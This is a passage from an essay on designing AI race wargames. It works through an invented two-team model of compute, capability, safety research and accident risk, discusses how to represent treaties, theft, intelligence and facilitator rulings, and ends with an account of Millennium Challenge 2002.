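One team, the leader, starts with 4 units of compute and uses shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The square root of 4 is 2, so in the first turn *K* rises by 0.50 × 2 = 1.00 and *Z* by 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, and compute grows by a quarter to 5. The follower starts with 2.56 units and uses shares of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. In a third run, the leader starts the same way but switches to shares of 0.75, 0 and 0.25 from turn 3. Every figure in the table is rounded, so a few sums look wrong by 0.01.

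| Team and turn | *C* at start | √*C* | *K* at end | *Z* at end | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | |
| Leader, 2 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 + 1.12 = 2.12 | 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 | |
| Leader, 3 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.12 + 1.25 = 3.37 | 1.06 + 0.63 = 1.68 | |
| Leader, 4 | 7.81 | 2.80 | 3.37 + 1.40 = 4.77 | 1.68 + 0.70 = 2.38 | exp(−2.00) = 14% |
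| Follower, 1 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 0 + 1.12 = 1.12 | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 | |
| Follower, 2 | 3.20 | 1.79 | 1.12 + 1.25 = 2.37 | 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 | |
| Follower, 3 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.37 + 1.40 = 3.77 | 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.27 | |
| Follower, 4 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 3.77 + 1.57 = 5.34 | 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38 | exp(−0.29) = 75% |
| Leader after switching, 3 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.12 + 1.88 = 3.99 | 1.06 + 0 = 1.06 | exp(−1.06) = 35% |

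The leader has more compute and has done far more safety research, but the follower has the more capable system at the end of every turn because it puts much more of its effort into capability. A leader that learns this after turn 2 has a strong reason to drop its safety work. If it does, it deploys alone on turn 3, while the follower, at 3.77, is just short of the threshold.

Whether the switch makes the world more dangerous depends on whether the first team to deploy can stop the other, which the equations don't specify. If both teams deploy on turn 4 and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 79 per cent. If the leader rushes and can then stop the follower from deploying, only the leader's own 35 per cent risk remains. But if the follower still deploys on turn 4, the chance of at least one accident rises to 84 per cent. The designer has to settle this rule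 before the game and tell the players, because it determines whether rushing is responsible.

The example also makes the strong assumption that, if a team never changes its shares, extra compute makes it faster without changing its risk. *Z* and *K* then grow in proportion, and the risk is exp(−4*s*/*x*) however much compute the team has. A critic could reasonably object that a more powerful system is harder to make safe, so the same ratio of safety to capability should protect less as *K* grows. Modelling this would require another term in the risk equation, with another invented number.

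The rule that a team deploys once *K* reaches 3.9 is an assumption about behaviour, and in a real session the players should decide when to deploy. In this model, if the follower held its system back on turn 4 and spent one more turn with 0.75 of its effort on safety and none on capability, its risk would fall from 75 to 18 per cent. According to the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, no team in that game delayed deployment over immediate safety concerns. Players of this game would see how much a delay reduced their risk, and it would be interesting to know whether that changed their decisions.

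### Diplomatic and covert moves as inputs

Most of what governments do in an AI race doesn't obviously correspond to any variable in three equations about effort. Each move has to be translated into a change in some quantity, and each translation adds an assumption.

| Move | Change in the model | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | The target's compute grows by less than *b* | How much of the supply the controls stop |
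| Theft of model weights | The thief's *K* rises to the victim's | Whether the victim's safety work comes with the weights |
| Monitored pause | The parties agree to keep *x* below a limit, and inspectors may catch a breach | The chance of detection |
| Pooled safety research | Each party's safety work adds to every party's *Z* | How well one company's methods work on another's system |
| Attack on data centres | The target's *C* falls | Whether research continues on what is left, and how the victim responds |

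If export controls halve the compute that the follower gains from its purchases, it still deploys on turn 4, with a *K* of 4.90 instead of 5.34 and the same 75 per cent risk. A complete ban on chips from the first turn doesn't delay it either. A sensible follower would respond to the ban by moving its chip budget into capability, with shares of 0.95, 0.05 and 0. It would then deploy on turn 3, a turn earlier, with a risk of 81 per cent.

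This result is an artefact of the example. The race is so short that buying new chips is a poor investment, and the ban only removes that option. Presenting the result to a ministry as evidence against export controls would be a serious mistake, but a player who sees it in a polished briefing might well read it that way. The real controls are also changing. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive to an AI company covering an advanced model. The example cannot represent this, because a team's capability affects nobody else until an accident happens.

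Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI system, and anyone who copies them has the system. The victim keeps its own copy, so theft raises the thief's *K* without lowering the victim's. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that nobody can unrelease stolen weights, so a later treaty shouldn't lower the thief's *K*. Suppose the follower steals the leader's weights on turn 3, just after the leader has rushed to a *K* of 3.99. The follower can now deploy as well. Its risk is 76 per cent if it has only its own safety research, or 35 per cent if the leader's safety work is built into the weights. Both assumptions are defensible, because the weights contain some safety training but not the monitoring or the staff who understand the system.

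A designer also has to give the theft a chance of success, but has little to base it on. Slides from the British site Professional Wargaming class cyber operations, along with politics and morale, as "unmeasurable" engagements, in which human nature or a lack of data is more important. The designer can still choose a figure, such as one in three, but should say that it is a choice.

For a pause, the designer has to decide what the agreement limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China restrict the size of new training runs. The restrictions could range from a mild slowdown to a complete stop, which correspond to different limits on *x* in the example. Suppose both teams stop capability research for turn 3 and then return to their old shares. If the follower uses the pause for safety, with shares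 of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, it still deploys on turn 4, but its risk drops from 75 to 16 per cent. If it uses the pause to buy chips instead, with shares of 0, 0.05 and 0.95, its risk is 69 per cent. The same treaty can therefore reduce risk a lot or very little, depending on how the players in a hybrid game use the pause.

The chance of detecting a cheat is harder to set. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition between states creates the mistrust that blocks credible verification. If so, a fixed 50 per cent chance assumes inspections that the teams' governments might never have agreed to. The designer could make the chance depend on the access the teams negotiate, perhaps 10 per cent for satellite images and 60 per cent for inspectors inside the data centres. These figures are also invented, but the teams would have to bargain for them.

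Pooling safety research has the largest effect of the five moves. If every unit of safety work counts fully for both teams from the first turn, the leader's risk on turn 4 falls from 14 to 10 per cent and the follower's from 75 to 13 per cent. If only half of each team's work transfers to the other's system, the follower's risk is 31 per cent. Full sharing also gives the follower a reason to stop its own safety work. It can move its last 0.05 from safety into capability and deploy on turn 3 with a 19 per cent risk, relying on the leader's research alone. Without the pool, the same choice would make an accident certain. The safety-performance tradeoff model describes this risk compensation, but in the game the players have to discover it themselves.

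An attack on data centres has surprisingly little effect, because research is proportional to the square root of compute. Suppose an attack on turn 3 destroys 60 per cent of the leader's compute after that turn's research. The leader starts turn 4 with 3.13 units instead of 7.81, but its research falls by only 37 per cent, and it still deploys on turn 4. The attacker would have to destroy about 86 per cent of the leader's compute to prevent deployment on that turn. An attack on turn 4 is too late to matter, because research comes before attacks in each turn.

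All this assumes that the leader's staff, data and plans survive, and that it calmly carries on with what is left. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that strikes on data centres blur the line between denying a rival economic resources and starting an armed conflict. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that states may begin with espionage and cyberattacks and escalate if those fail. The equations here don't cover war, so although the program can calculate the lost compute, the victim's government has to decide how to respond, and the facilitator will have to rule on much of what follows.

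### What each team sees

The program stores an exact value for every quantity, but the teams should not know all of these values exactly. The UK Ministry of Defence treats how much intelligence players receive as a design choice, ranging from full disclosure to a closed game, in which players learn only what an umpire thinks they would know. A classic closed Kriegsspiel used three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires.

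An AI race game can use a formula in place of the umpire's judgement. Each company might see its own compute and capability exactly, and its rival's capability multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. After turn 2, the follower's true *K* is 2.37. If the factor were 0.85, the leader, whose own *K* is 2.12, would see 2.02 and think it was slightly ahead. If the factor were 1.2, the leader would see 2.85 and probably panic. The leader's switch on turn 3, and the extra accident risk it brings, could therefore depend on one random number in a report, which is another reason to keep the reports in the record.

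The error should also persist from turn to turn. If the program draws a new factor every turn, a careful team can average the estimates and soon learn the true value. Real intelligence services can be wrong in the same direction for years, so it is more realistic to draw one factor for each rival at the start and change it only when a team invests in better intelligence.

It is harder to represent what a company knows about its own accident risk. Anyone with the formula could calculate the risk to the nearest per cent, which no real developer can do. One solution is to hide *Z* and report test results instead. The program runs five simulated tests, each of which fails with a probability equal to the true risk, and tells the company how many failed. A company with a 35 per cent risk would see no failures about 12 per cent of the time, and might deploy in good faith. This method generously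 assumes that tests before deployment are representative of what happens afterwards.

Governments should usually know less than the companies. In the European exercises for senior officials, governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share, and Shamir and colleagues report that these governments could not confidently assess the risk from that information. The simplest way to represent this is to let the company write its own report to its government, truthful or not, and let the government pay for a chance to see the company's real sheet.

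The reports should describe effects and leave the teams to judge whether a plan is working. CSIAC points out that both sides in a wargame may look at the results and believe they are succeeding, as happens in real operations. Teams can also learn too much from a score alone. Contrary Research gives each team four private scores and hides everyone else's until the end, but also shows how much each score has changed since the last round. A team whose score has dropped by eight for no visible reason can guess that somebody has acted against it. An undetected theft of weights should not change anything in the victim's report.

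Accidents and attacks can look the same from outside, and a game can use that. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models through simulated nuclear crises in which an action taken at high tension had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of escalating by accident. Only the state responsible knew that the escalation was unintended, and it could admit the accident or exploit the ambiguity. A data-centre fire would work well as a similar accident, because it reduces *C* by as much as sabotage would and the report of the fire doesn't have to give the cause.

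The rules should make some information public. In Intelligence Rising, at least one of a team's two actions each round has to be public, which gives the other teams something to respond to and helps the team conceal any secret action. *AI Arms and Influence* gave its players a record of what each side had announced and then done over the last five turns, and kept serious betrayals on record for longer. Human teams remember betrayals without help, but a printed list of promises would help a player who joins halfway through.

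The estimate of the time left may be the most influential line in the report. Smith and colleagues found that participants' advice in the Two Moonshots exercise depended on how long they thought they had to act. A leader that knows the threshold is 3.9 can work out almost exactly when its rival will reach it. If it knows only that the threshold is probably between 3 and 6, it has to decide how much safety work to finish without knowing whether it has one turn left or three.

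### How long a turn should represent

Long turns let a short session cover many years, but they hide which team is ahead and by how much. In the example, both teams deploy on turn 4, which looks like a tie. If research proceeds evenly through the turn, the follower reaches 3.9 about two weeks into the half-year and the leader about ten weeks in, so the follower is ahead by eight weeks. When the leader switches, it reaches 3.9 in the last weeks of turn 3 and beats the follower by a little over three weeks. On the board, this looks like a lead of a whole turn, so the players would not know that the leader had accepted a 35 per cent risk instead of 14 per cent for a three-week advantage.

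Turns in an AI race game should be shorter than any delay that matters to the question, such as the time needed to build data centres, negotiate treaties or test a finished system. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a 1905 wargame in which Major General Grierson ran a war between Germany and France over five months, with detailed planning in real time. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, too long to save France. With monthly turns, the planned crossing and the simulated crossing would have been only one turn apart, and with half-yearly turns there would have been no difference.

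Session length limits how much a team can decide in each round. Intelligence Rising has four to six rounds of about half an hour each. In the Contrary Research game, the published phases of a round total six and a half minutes, in which a team has to set its strategy for half a year. The game's rules also list six rounds of about six months each for mid-2026 to mid-2028, a two-year period, although six half-years make three years. A narrator can gloss over the difference, but a core model needs a definite timespan, because compute that grows by 25 per cent each half-year multiplies by 2.4 in two years and by 3.8 in three.

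A designer who changes the length of a turn also has to change the numbers in the equations. If the example moves from half-years to quarters, each turn should produce half as much research, and a team whose compute grew by 25 per cent a turn should now grow it by about 12 per cent. A 30 per cent chance that inspectors catch a cheat in half a year becomes about 16 per cent per quarter. If the designer keeps the old figures, the race will run twice as fast and inspectors will catch cheats much more often than intended.

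### Drawing the accident or reporting its probability

When the leader deploys with a 14 per cent risk, the facilitator can roll dice to see whether an accident happens or just announce the probability. CSIAC describes the same choice in combat models. In a deterministic system, a naval gun that fires 100 rounds with a one in four chance of hitting scores 25 hits every time. A stochastic system adds a random element, because no model includes everything that could affect a real operation. Averages work well for a hundred shells, since the number of hits will usually be close to 25, but they make little sense for a single catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't.

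People also react differently to a probability when they expect to roll for it. The blog Isegoria reproduces a wargaming consultant's story about a British headquarters whose plan depended on breaking through an enemy position. The staff had three times the enemy's strength and assumed they would succeed. When the consultant asked what the ratio meant, an analyst put the chance of success at about 70 per cent. The consultant then handed the general a large rubber die and asked whether he would be happy to roll it in front of his peers, with a 5 or a 6 meaning failure. The general had the plan revised almost at once. This is only an anecdote, but a company's board might react the same way to a 14 per cent accident risk. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that moving results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

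But players can learn the wrong lesson from a single draw. If both teams deploy on turn 4, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the careful leader has an accident and the reckless follower doesn't, and players will remember that game. Much more often, one time in four, the follower has no accident. An analyst learns more from the probability of an accident than from the draw, because the draw mixes the team's decisions with luck.

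The two methods can be combined. The AI Futures Project's exercise already uses a dice roll at the start to set the AI's values, as Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Before an AI race game, the facilitator could draw a number from 1 to 100 for each company and seal it in an envelope. A company has an accident if its number is no higher than its percentage risk when it deploys. The facilitator still records the probability for analysis, and the players find out whether an accident happened. If the leader's number is 27 and it rushes to deploy at 35 per cent risk, it has an accident. When the facilitator opens the envelope, the players can see that the company would have been safe at 14 per cent.

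## Running the model before any players arrive

In a baseline run, programs play the whole game in place of the human teams. Each program fills in its team's sheet using a short decision rule, such as "put a quarter of our effort into safety every turn", and the core model works as it will in the live session. A human session takes several hours, but a computer can play the invented two-team example in a fraction of a second, so the designer can try hundreds of strategies and settings before inviting anyone.

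Without baseline runs, the designer first sees what the equations imply during the game itself, and can't separate that from the effects of the players' choices. If programmed teams that never bargain, lie or panic end in catastrophe in nine runs out of ten, a catastrophe with human teams is very little evidence of how people behave.

The model doesn't always have to come first. Davis recommends the order model, game, model when a model already contains much knowledge but may lack options that real decision-makers would consider. The Seoul crisis game started from such a model, confirmed much of it, and led the researchers to add options. Other approaches suit a subject with no good model, or a sponsor who mainly wants new ideas. In *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2022), Davis calls the model, game, model order an important way to connect games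 to analysis, but not the only one.

RAND's study of deterrence in space ran a manual game before starting the expensive programming. *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) reports that the players kept escalating because they felt they had to look strong, as the model had predicted. They also took actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model had left out, so the researchers added signalling. An AI race game with a dozen equations takes little enough work to program first, but its designer should expect the model to have similar omissions.

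### Programming the teams

The decision rules can be crude if there are several of them. One program might keep the same shares every turn, another might drop its safety work when its rival seems to be ahead, and a third might deploy only when its accident risk falls below some limit. A program that fills in its sheet at random is good at finding mistakes because it tries combinations that no sensible person would. A programmed team can also play by the equilibrium formula that the designer removed from a published race model.

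These rules are behavioural assumptions, so the designer should store them separately from the core model and label each result with the rules that produced it.

The designer can program the leader from the invented example to abandon safety after turn 2 if its intelligence report shows the follower ahead. In these runs, the report's error factor is equally likely to take any value between 0.8 and 1.2. Against the original follower, the leader switches in 77 per cent of runs. Against a more careful follower, which puts 0.55 of its effort into capability and 0.20 into safety, the leader is ahead after turn 2, but errors in the report still cause it to switch in 16 per cent of runs. The designer can use these results to see how often the report alone would give a human team a reason to rush.

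The number of runs grows quickly as the model gains variables. Five strategies for each of two teams, three accident formulas, three rates of compute growth and two rules about deployment make 450 combinations, few enough to run them all. Ten uncertain quantities with three values each make 59,049 combinations for every pair of strategies, and a larger model would have so many that only a sample could be run. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) treats the choice of sample as the central problem of the method. It argues that when nobody knows enough to build a faithful model, the analyst has to defend the research strategy instead, including the collection of models and the way of sampling from it.

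### Setting the ranges

The evidence is best for compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

A core model usually tracks the stock of compute, which can keep growing even when sales are flat. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The growth rate also depends on what the compute is used for. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year when raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. If most of the progress in the game comes from AI systems doing research, the growth in agent capacity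 may be the relevant figure.

Leading companies can also grow faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Spending is a poorer guide to this growth because a dollar buys more computing each year.

Compute growth of 2.5 to 4 times a year is therefore reasonable for a leading company. With half-year turns, compute should multiply each turn by the square root of the yearly figure, or about 1.6 to 2.0. In the invented example, it multiplies by only 1.25 each turn, or less than 1.6 times a year, which is well below the yearly range.

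The other quantities have much less behind them. The ranges in this table are suggestions for a first set of runs.

| Quantity | Range to run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of a leading company's compute | 2.5 to 4 times | Estimates from chip sales and company data |
| The leader's starting compute relative to the follower's | Equal to 7 times | Estimates for countries, not for rival companies |
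| Research gained from four times the compute | 1.5 to 3 times | Growth models, which disagree |
| Chance that inspectors catch a breach | 10 to 60 per cent | A guess |
| Accident coefficient (4 in the example) | 2 to 8 | None |
| Whether the first deployment stops the others | Yes and no | None |

The accident function needs the clearest label because its coefficient and the shape of its curve are both guesses. Expert opinion doesn't settle either one, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite surveys on AI risk as a sign of how uncertain the subject is. A designer who writes "2 to 8" beside "2.5 to 4 times" should add that the first range could be wrong by any amount, or readers will assume both came from data.

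Ranges also go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to choose observable triggers for revising their assumptions. In one of its examples, planners revisit the scenarios with long timelines once AI systems automate more than half of AI research. The designer of a game that will run for several years could list similar triggers beside each range.

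### Exploring instead of predicting

After Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed weeks to get there. In the meantime, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues in combat simulation to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics then wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

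One way to use the model before players arrive is exploratory modelling, which means running computational experiments to find out what follows from many different assumptions, without treating any of them as the best estimate. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes this from the more familiar practice of putting everything known about a system into one model and using it to predict. Exploratory modelling can't predict what will happen, but it can show that a plan works only if a particular assumption is true.

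Robust decision-making is a method for choosing a plan by testing it in a model. The analyst runs a proposed plan through many plausible futures and looks for conditions that the failures have in common, such as fast growth in compute combined with weak inspections. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding an early sign to watch for and a response to it, and runs the model again. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that a military should buy.

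The method is for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the right numbers to put into it. An average is misleading under those conditions. If a designer gives two rival rules a 50 per cent chance each because there is no reason to prefer either, the average depends on a number with no evidence behind it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive on problems like climate change, and says that robust decision-making aims at better decisions instead.

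Climate economists have also found that varying the numbers inside one model isn't enough. One earlier study used a single model of the climate and the economy, and tried three values each for climate sensitivity and the damage from warming. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) instead samples different structures for such models, and finds that a policy meant to hold up across them has to cut emissions faster. An AI race game also has structural choices, which are easy to overlook because they look like rules of play.

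### A rule that matters more than the accident coefficient

The invented example can use different rules for what happens after a team deploys. The runs below give the chance of at least one accident. In them, the leader either keeps its steady shares or drops its safety work from turn 3 and deploys a turn early, while the follower stays reckless throughout. The runs assume that accidents are independent and that two teams deploying on the same turn can't stop each other.

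| Leader's choice and the rule | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 | Coefficient 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, and both teams deploy on turn 4 | 92% | 79% | 57% |
| Switch, and the first deployment ends the race | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Switch, and the follower still deploys on turn 4 | 95% | 84% | 62% |

In these runs, switching is safer if the first deployment ends the race, and more dangerous if the follower still deploys. Changing the coefficient from 4 to 2 or 8 changes every figure substantially, but does not change which choice is safer under either rule.

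The reason is the ratio of safety work to capability, which is 0.50 for the steady leader, 0.27 for the leader that switches and 0.07 for the follower. If the first deployment ends the race, switching replaces two deployments, one of them at 0.07, with a single deployment at 0.27. If it doesn't, switching makes the leader's own system less safe and leaves the follower's as dangerous as before. Any formula in which risk falls as this ratio rises would give the same ranking in each case, so improving the accident function would not help the designer with this choice.

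The rule could instead give the leader that deploys early some chance of stopping the follower. With a coefficient of 4, switching lowers the total risk if that chance is above about 11 per cent. The break-even chance is 8 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and 9 per cent with a coefficient of 8.

This is more useful to a sponsor than a verdict on which choice is better, because standard methods of choosing disagree. Max-min picks the plan with the best worst case, which is staying steady, with a worst-case risk of 79 per cent against 84 for switching. Min-max regret compares each plan with the best one under the same rule and picks the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall. This favours switching, which is at most 5 percentage points worse than staying steady, while staying steady can be 44 points worse than switching. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review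 of methods in climate economics, describes max-min as often too conservative. Averaging the risks under the two rules would give switching a 59 per cent risk, which is not its risk under either rule.

Rushing to beat a careful rival helps only if safety work is fairly ineffective. In further runs, the careful follower replaced the reckless one. It also deploys on turn 4, but its safety ratio of 0.36 is higher than the switching leader's, so the argument from ratios no longer works and the outcome depends on the coefficient. If the first deployment ends the race, switching lowers the total risk from 67 to 59 per cent with a coefficient of 2, but raises it from 34 to 35 per cent with a coefficient of 4 and from 7 to 12 per cent with a coefficient of 8.

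Realistic growth in compute weakens the case for switching even further. If a quarter of a team's effort makes its compute grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and the deployment threshold stays at 3.9, the reckless follower deploys on turn 3. Switching then only lets the leader deploy on the same turn. It raises the total risk from 75 to 85 per cent if the first deployment ends the race, and from 79 to 85 per cent if it doesn't. If compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, both teams deploy on turn 3 even without the switch, so switching gains no time. The leader's switch was worthwhile only because compute in the example grew unrealistically slowly. A higher threshold might restore the original pattern, and the designer can check this with a few more seconds of computing.

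### Where to use the human games

Human sessions are scarce, so they should go to cases where the baseline runs disagree or the result depends on how people behave. In the example, with a steady leader and a coefficient of 4, moving 0.15 of the follower's effort from capability to safety cuts the total risk from 79 to 34 per cent. A programmer can script either follower, but only sessions with a human team can show how people in second place behave and whether an offer to share safety research changes that.

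The leader's response to a bad intelligence report is another good subject. The program switched whenever the report showed its rival even slightly ahead. People might ask for a second opinion, call the other company or ignore the report.

Human games can't resolve every disagreement between baseline runs. Players know no more than the designer about whether the first advanced AI system could stop its rivals, because that depends on the technology. The games can still show how teams act under each version of the rule, or when nobody has told them which version is true. If a leader rushed even when rushing couldn't stop the follower, that would be an interesting finding about people, whether or not the rule matched the real technology.

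Some questions aren't worth a session until the designer has repaired the model. The example model gives the faulty result that a chip ban never delays the follower, so players who spent several evenings negotiating over export controls would only be acting out that error.

### Warning signs

A single strategy that beats all the others is a common sign of a design problem, and the invented example has one, which is to buy no chips. A leader that buys none and splits its effort two to one between capability and safety deploys on turn 3 with a 14 per cent risk, a turn earlier than the steady leader and at the same risk. A follower that buys none and puts 0.82 of its effort into capability and 0.18 into safety also deploys on turn 3, with a risk of 42 per cent instead of 75. Buying chips never gives either team more research within three turns than buying none. Human teams that noticed this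 would all play alike, and those that didn't would do badly for a reason unrelated to AI.

Faster growth in compute fixes this problem but creates the opposite one, where every team should put all its effort into chips at the start. If a quarter of a team's effort adds 58 per cent to its compute, and larger purchases add in proportion, a leader that spends all of turn 1 on chips and buys none afterwards has done 7.3 units of research by the end of turn 3, compared with 6 for a leader that never buys any. GATE's rule for chip prices would discourage this strategy, so the designer might borrow it and run the strategies again.

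The designer should also check whether the first turn settles the outcome. An easy test is to keep each team's first sheet, replace the later ones with random choices, and count how often the same team wins. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the two companies in the example started with compute in that proportion, the steady leader would deploy on turn 4, and the follower couldn't deploy before turn 5, whatever it wrote on its sheets.

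That might be realistic, although national totals cover many companies, and one Chinese company could hold a large part of its country's share. But the people playing the follower would have no useful decision to make about their budget. They would have to rely on theft, sabotage and diplomacy, so the designer would need to work out those moves in far more detail than the research budget, or start the teams closer together.

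Safety spending can also have almost no effect. When both teams deploy on turn 4, the follower keeps the total risk at 75 per cent even if the leader's system is perfectly safe. The leader's players could reasonably conclude that safety work is pointless, and the designer should anticipate this. If neither team's safety spending makes any difference, the scale of the accident formula is probably wrong. With a coefficient of 0.1, the steady leader has a 95 per cent chance of an accident despite all its safety work, and with a coefficient of 100, the reckless follower's chance is below 0.1 per cent.

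## Ruling on moves the model does not cover

Players will always make moves that the core model does not cover, because the designer chooses the variables before the session and the teams can propose anything during it. For example, an American government might nationalise its leading company, two companies might secretly agree to slow down, or a Chinese team might propose an international court for AI disputes. The invented example has terms for effort, compute, capability and safety research, but none for ownership, secrecy or law.

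Some of these moves need no ruling. A secret deal to slow down matters only if the companies then write smaller shares for capability on their sheets, and the equations can handle that. Nationalisation may only change who fills in the sheet. The facilitator has to rule when a move would change a quantity directly or create something the model doesn't contain. The facilitator can then forbid the move, map it to an existing input, override the result, or stop and change the model.

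### One seizure, four responses

Suppose half of the leader's compute is in a third country. On turn 1, the follower persuades that country's government to seize the data centres and hand them over. Without the seizure, both teams would deploy on turn 4.

| Response | What it assumes | Follower deploys | Leader deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the move | The seizure never happens | Turn 4 | Turn 4 |
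| Map it to compute | Every seized chip works for the follower at once | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
| Override the result | The follower can't use the chips | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
| Change the model | Half the chips work after one turn | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |

Forbidding the move keeps the session on schedule, but the game then can't show whether a team in second place would try to seize compute, or how the leader would respond. Players may also feel they have little influence. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a tabletop role-playing game run by one language model, while another rejects moves that break the rules. In a small test, nine experts generally thought the rejections were legitimate, but most said their choices had only a slight effect on the game. The rejections may not have been the cause. Players will accept a ban more easily if the briefing announced it.

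Mapping the move onto the model takes about a minute. The leader has 5 units of compute after turn 1, so the seizure moves 2.5 units to the follower, which then has 5.7 instead of 3.2. If the facilitator writes the mapping down, later sessions can treat a seizure the same way. However, the mapping assumes that the follower can run the data centres without the leader's staff and software, and that assumption alone brings the follower's deployment forward by a turn.

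A facilitator who finds this absurd can override it, perhaps by ruling that the leader locked the machines remotely. An override can take account of facts that the equations leave out, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising do for most policy actions, but another facilitator might rule differently. The follower deploys on turn 3 if it can use more than about 13 per cent of the seized chips, so it would deploy on turn 4 if a facilitator allowed it 10 per cent and on turn 3 if another allowed it 25 per cent. An assistant can work out this threshold and ask the facilitator whether the follower could get an eighth of the chips running, without saying what follows from each answer. The facilitator can judge this more easily than an exact percentage, and would find it harder to favour one result without knowing which answer leads to it.

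An experiment in *Thumb on the scale* gives some idea of how much this freedom matters. It replayed 378 player actions with the dice rolls fixed, so that only the adjudication could change the outcome. Running the same AI judge a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the judge started from a rulebook figure it could adjust, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the figure on its own. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than these AI judges, but starting from the model's figure and giving a reason for each departure takes very little effort.

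The last option is to stop the game and add an equation for seized compute, with a usable fraction and a delay. Every team can then plan around the same rule. But the designer has to invent both numbers while everyone waits, and the effect of one depends on the other. A delay of one turn, for example, raises the break-even fraction from 13 to 31 per cent. Nobody will have checked whether the new rule makes seizure the best strategy for every team. The session can also no longer be compared with earlier ones, because by Thorson's definition it is now a different simulation.

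For most moves, the facilitator should try mapping first and override only results that nobody at the table could defend. New equations can usually wait until after the session, when the designer has time to repeat the baseline runs.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over such rulings concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week American military exercise that cost $250 million. The US Joint Forces Command ran it to test new concepts for fast, information-led warfare, in a scenario set in 2007. In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said the exercise involved 13,500 service members at nine live sites and 17 simulation sites, and linked 42 modelling and simulation programs.

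Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the Red team, which played a hostile force in the Persian Gulf. When Blue, the American side, issued an ultimatum, Van Riper struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

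Real troops were waiting to practise a landing in the live part of the exercise, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan therefore told the controllers to refloat the simulated fleet.

Van Riper described the rulings in the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon later declassified in part (National Security Archive, 2024). A retired naval officer had assessed the damage ship by ship and judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says they worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

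Under the night rules of 29 July, Blue could start combat on land but Red could not. From that day, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's forces through the chief of staff. One order was to switch on Red's air-defence radars and absorb the expected Blue strikes. When Blue lacked the forces to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. They also refused a request to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, because Blue's deployment plan was running on a computer they couldn't interrupt.

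Officials gave three different reasons for refusing Red's request to use chemical weapons. On 29 July, the director said that their use didn't fit the character written for Red's commander. On 1 August, the controllers said that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September, Kernan told reporters that the live troops couldn't have waited for the chemicals to clear. Each could be a good reason, but an analyst can't tell which one led to the refusal.

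Kernan defended the constraints as normal for an experiment with live forces, and thought the linked software had exaggerated Red's success. The live ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to the same positions, within sight of the shore. A real fleet would normally have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model because those systems kept attacking civilian traffic.

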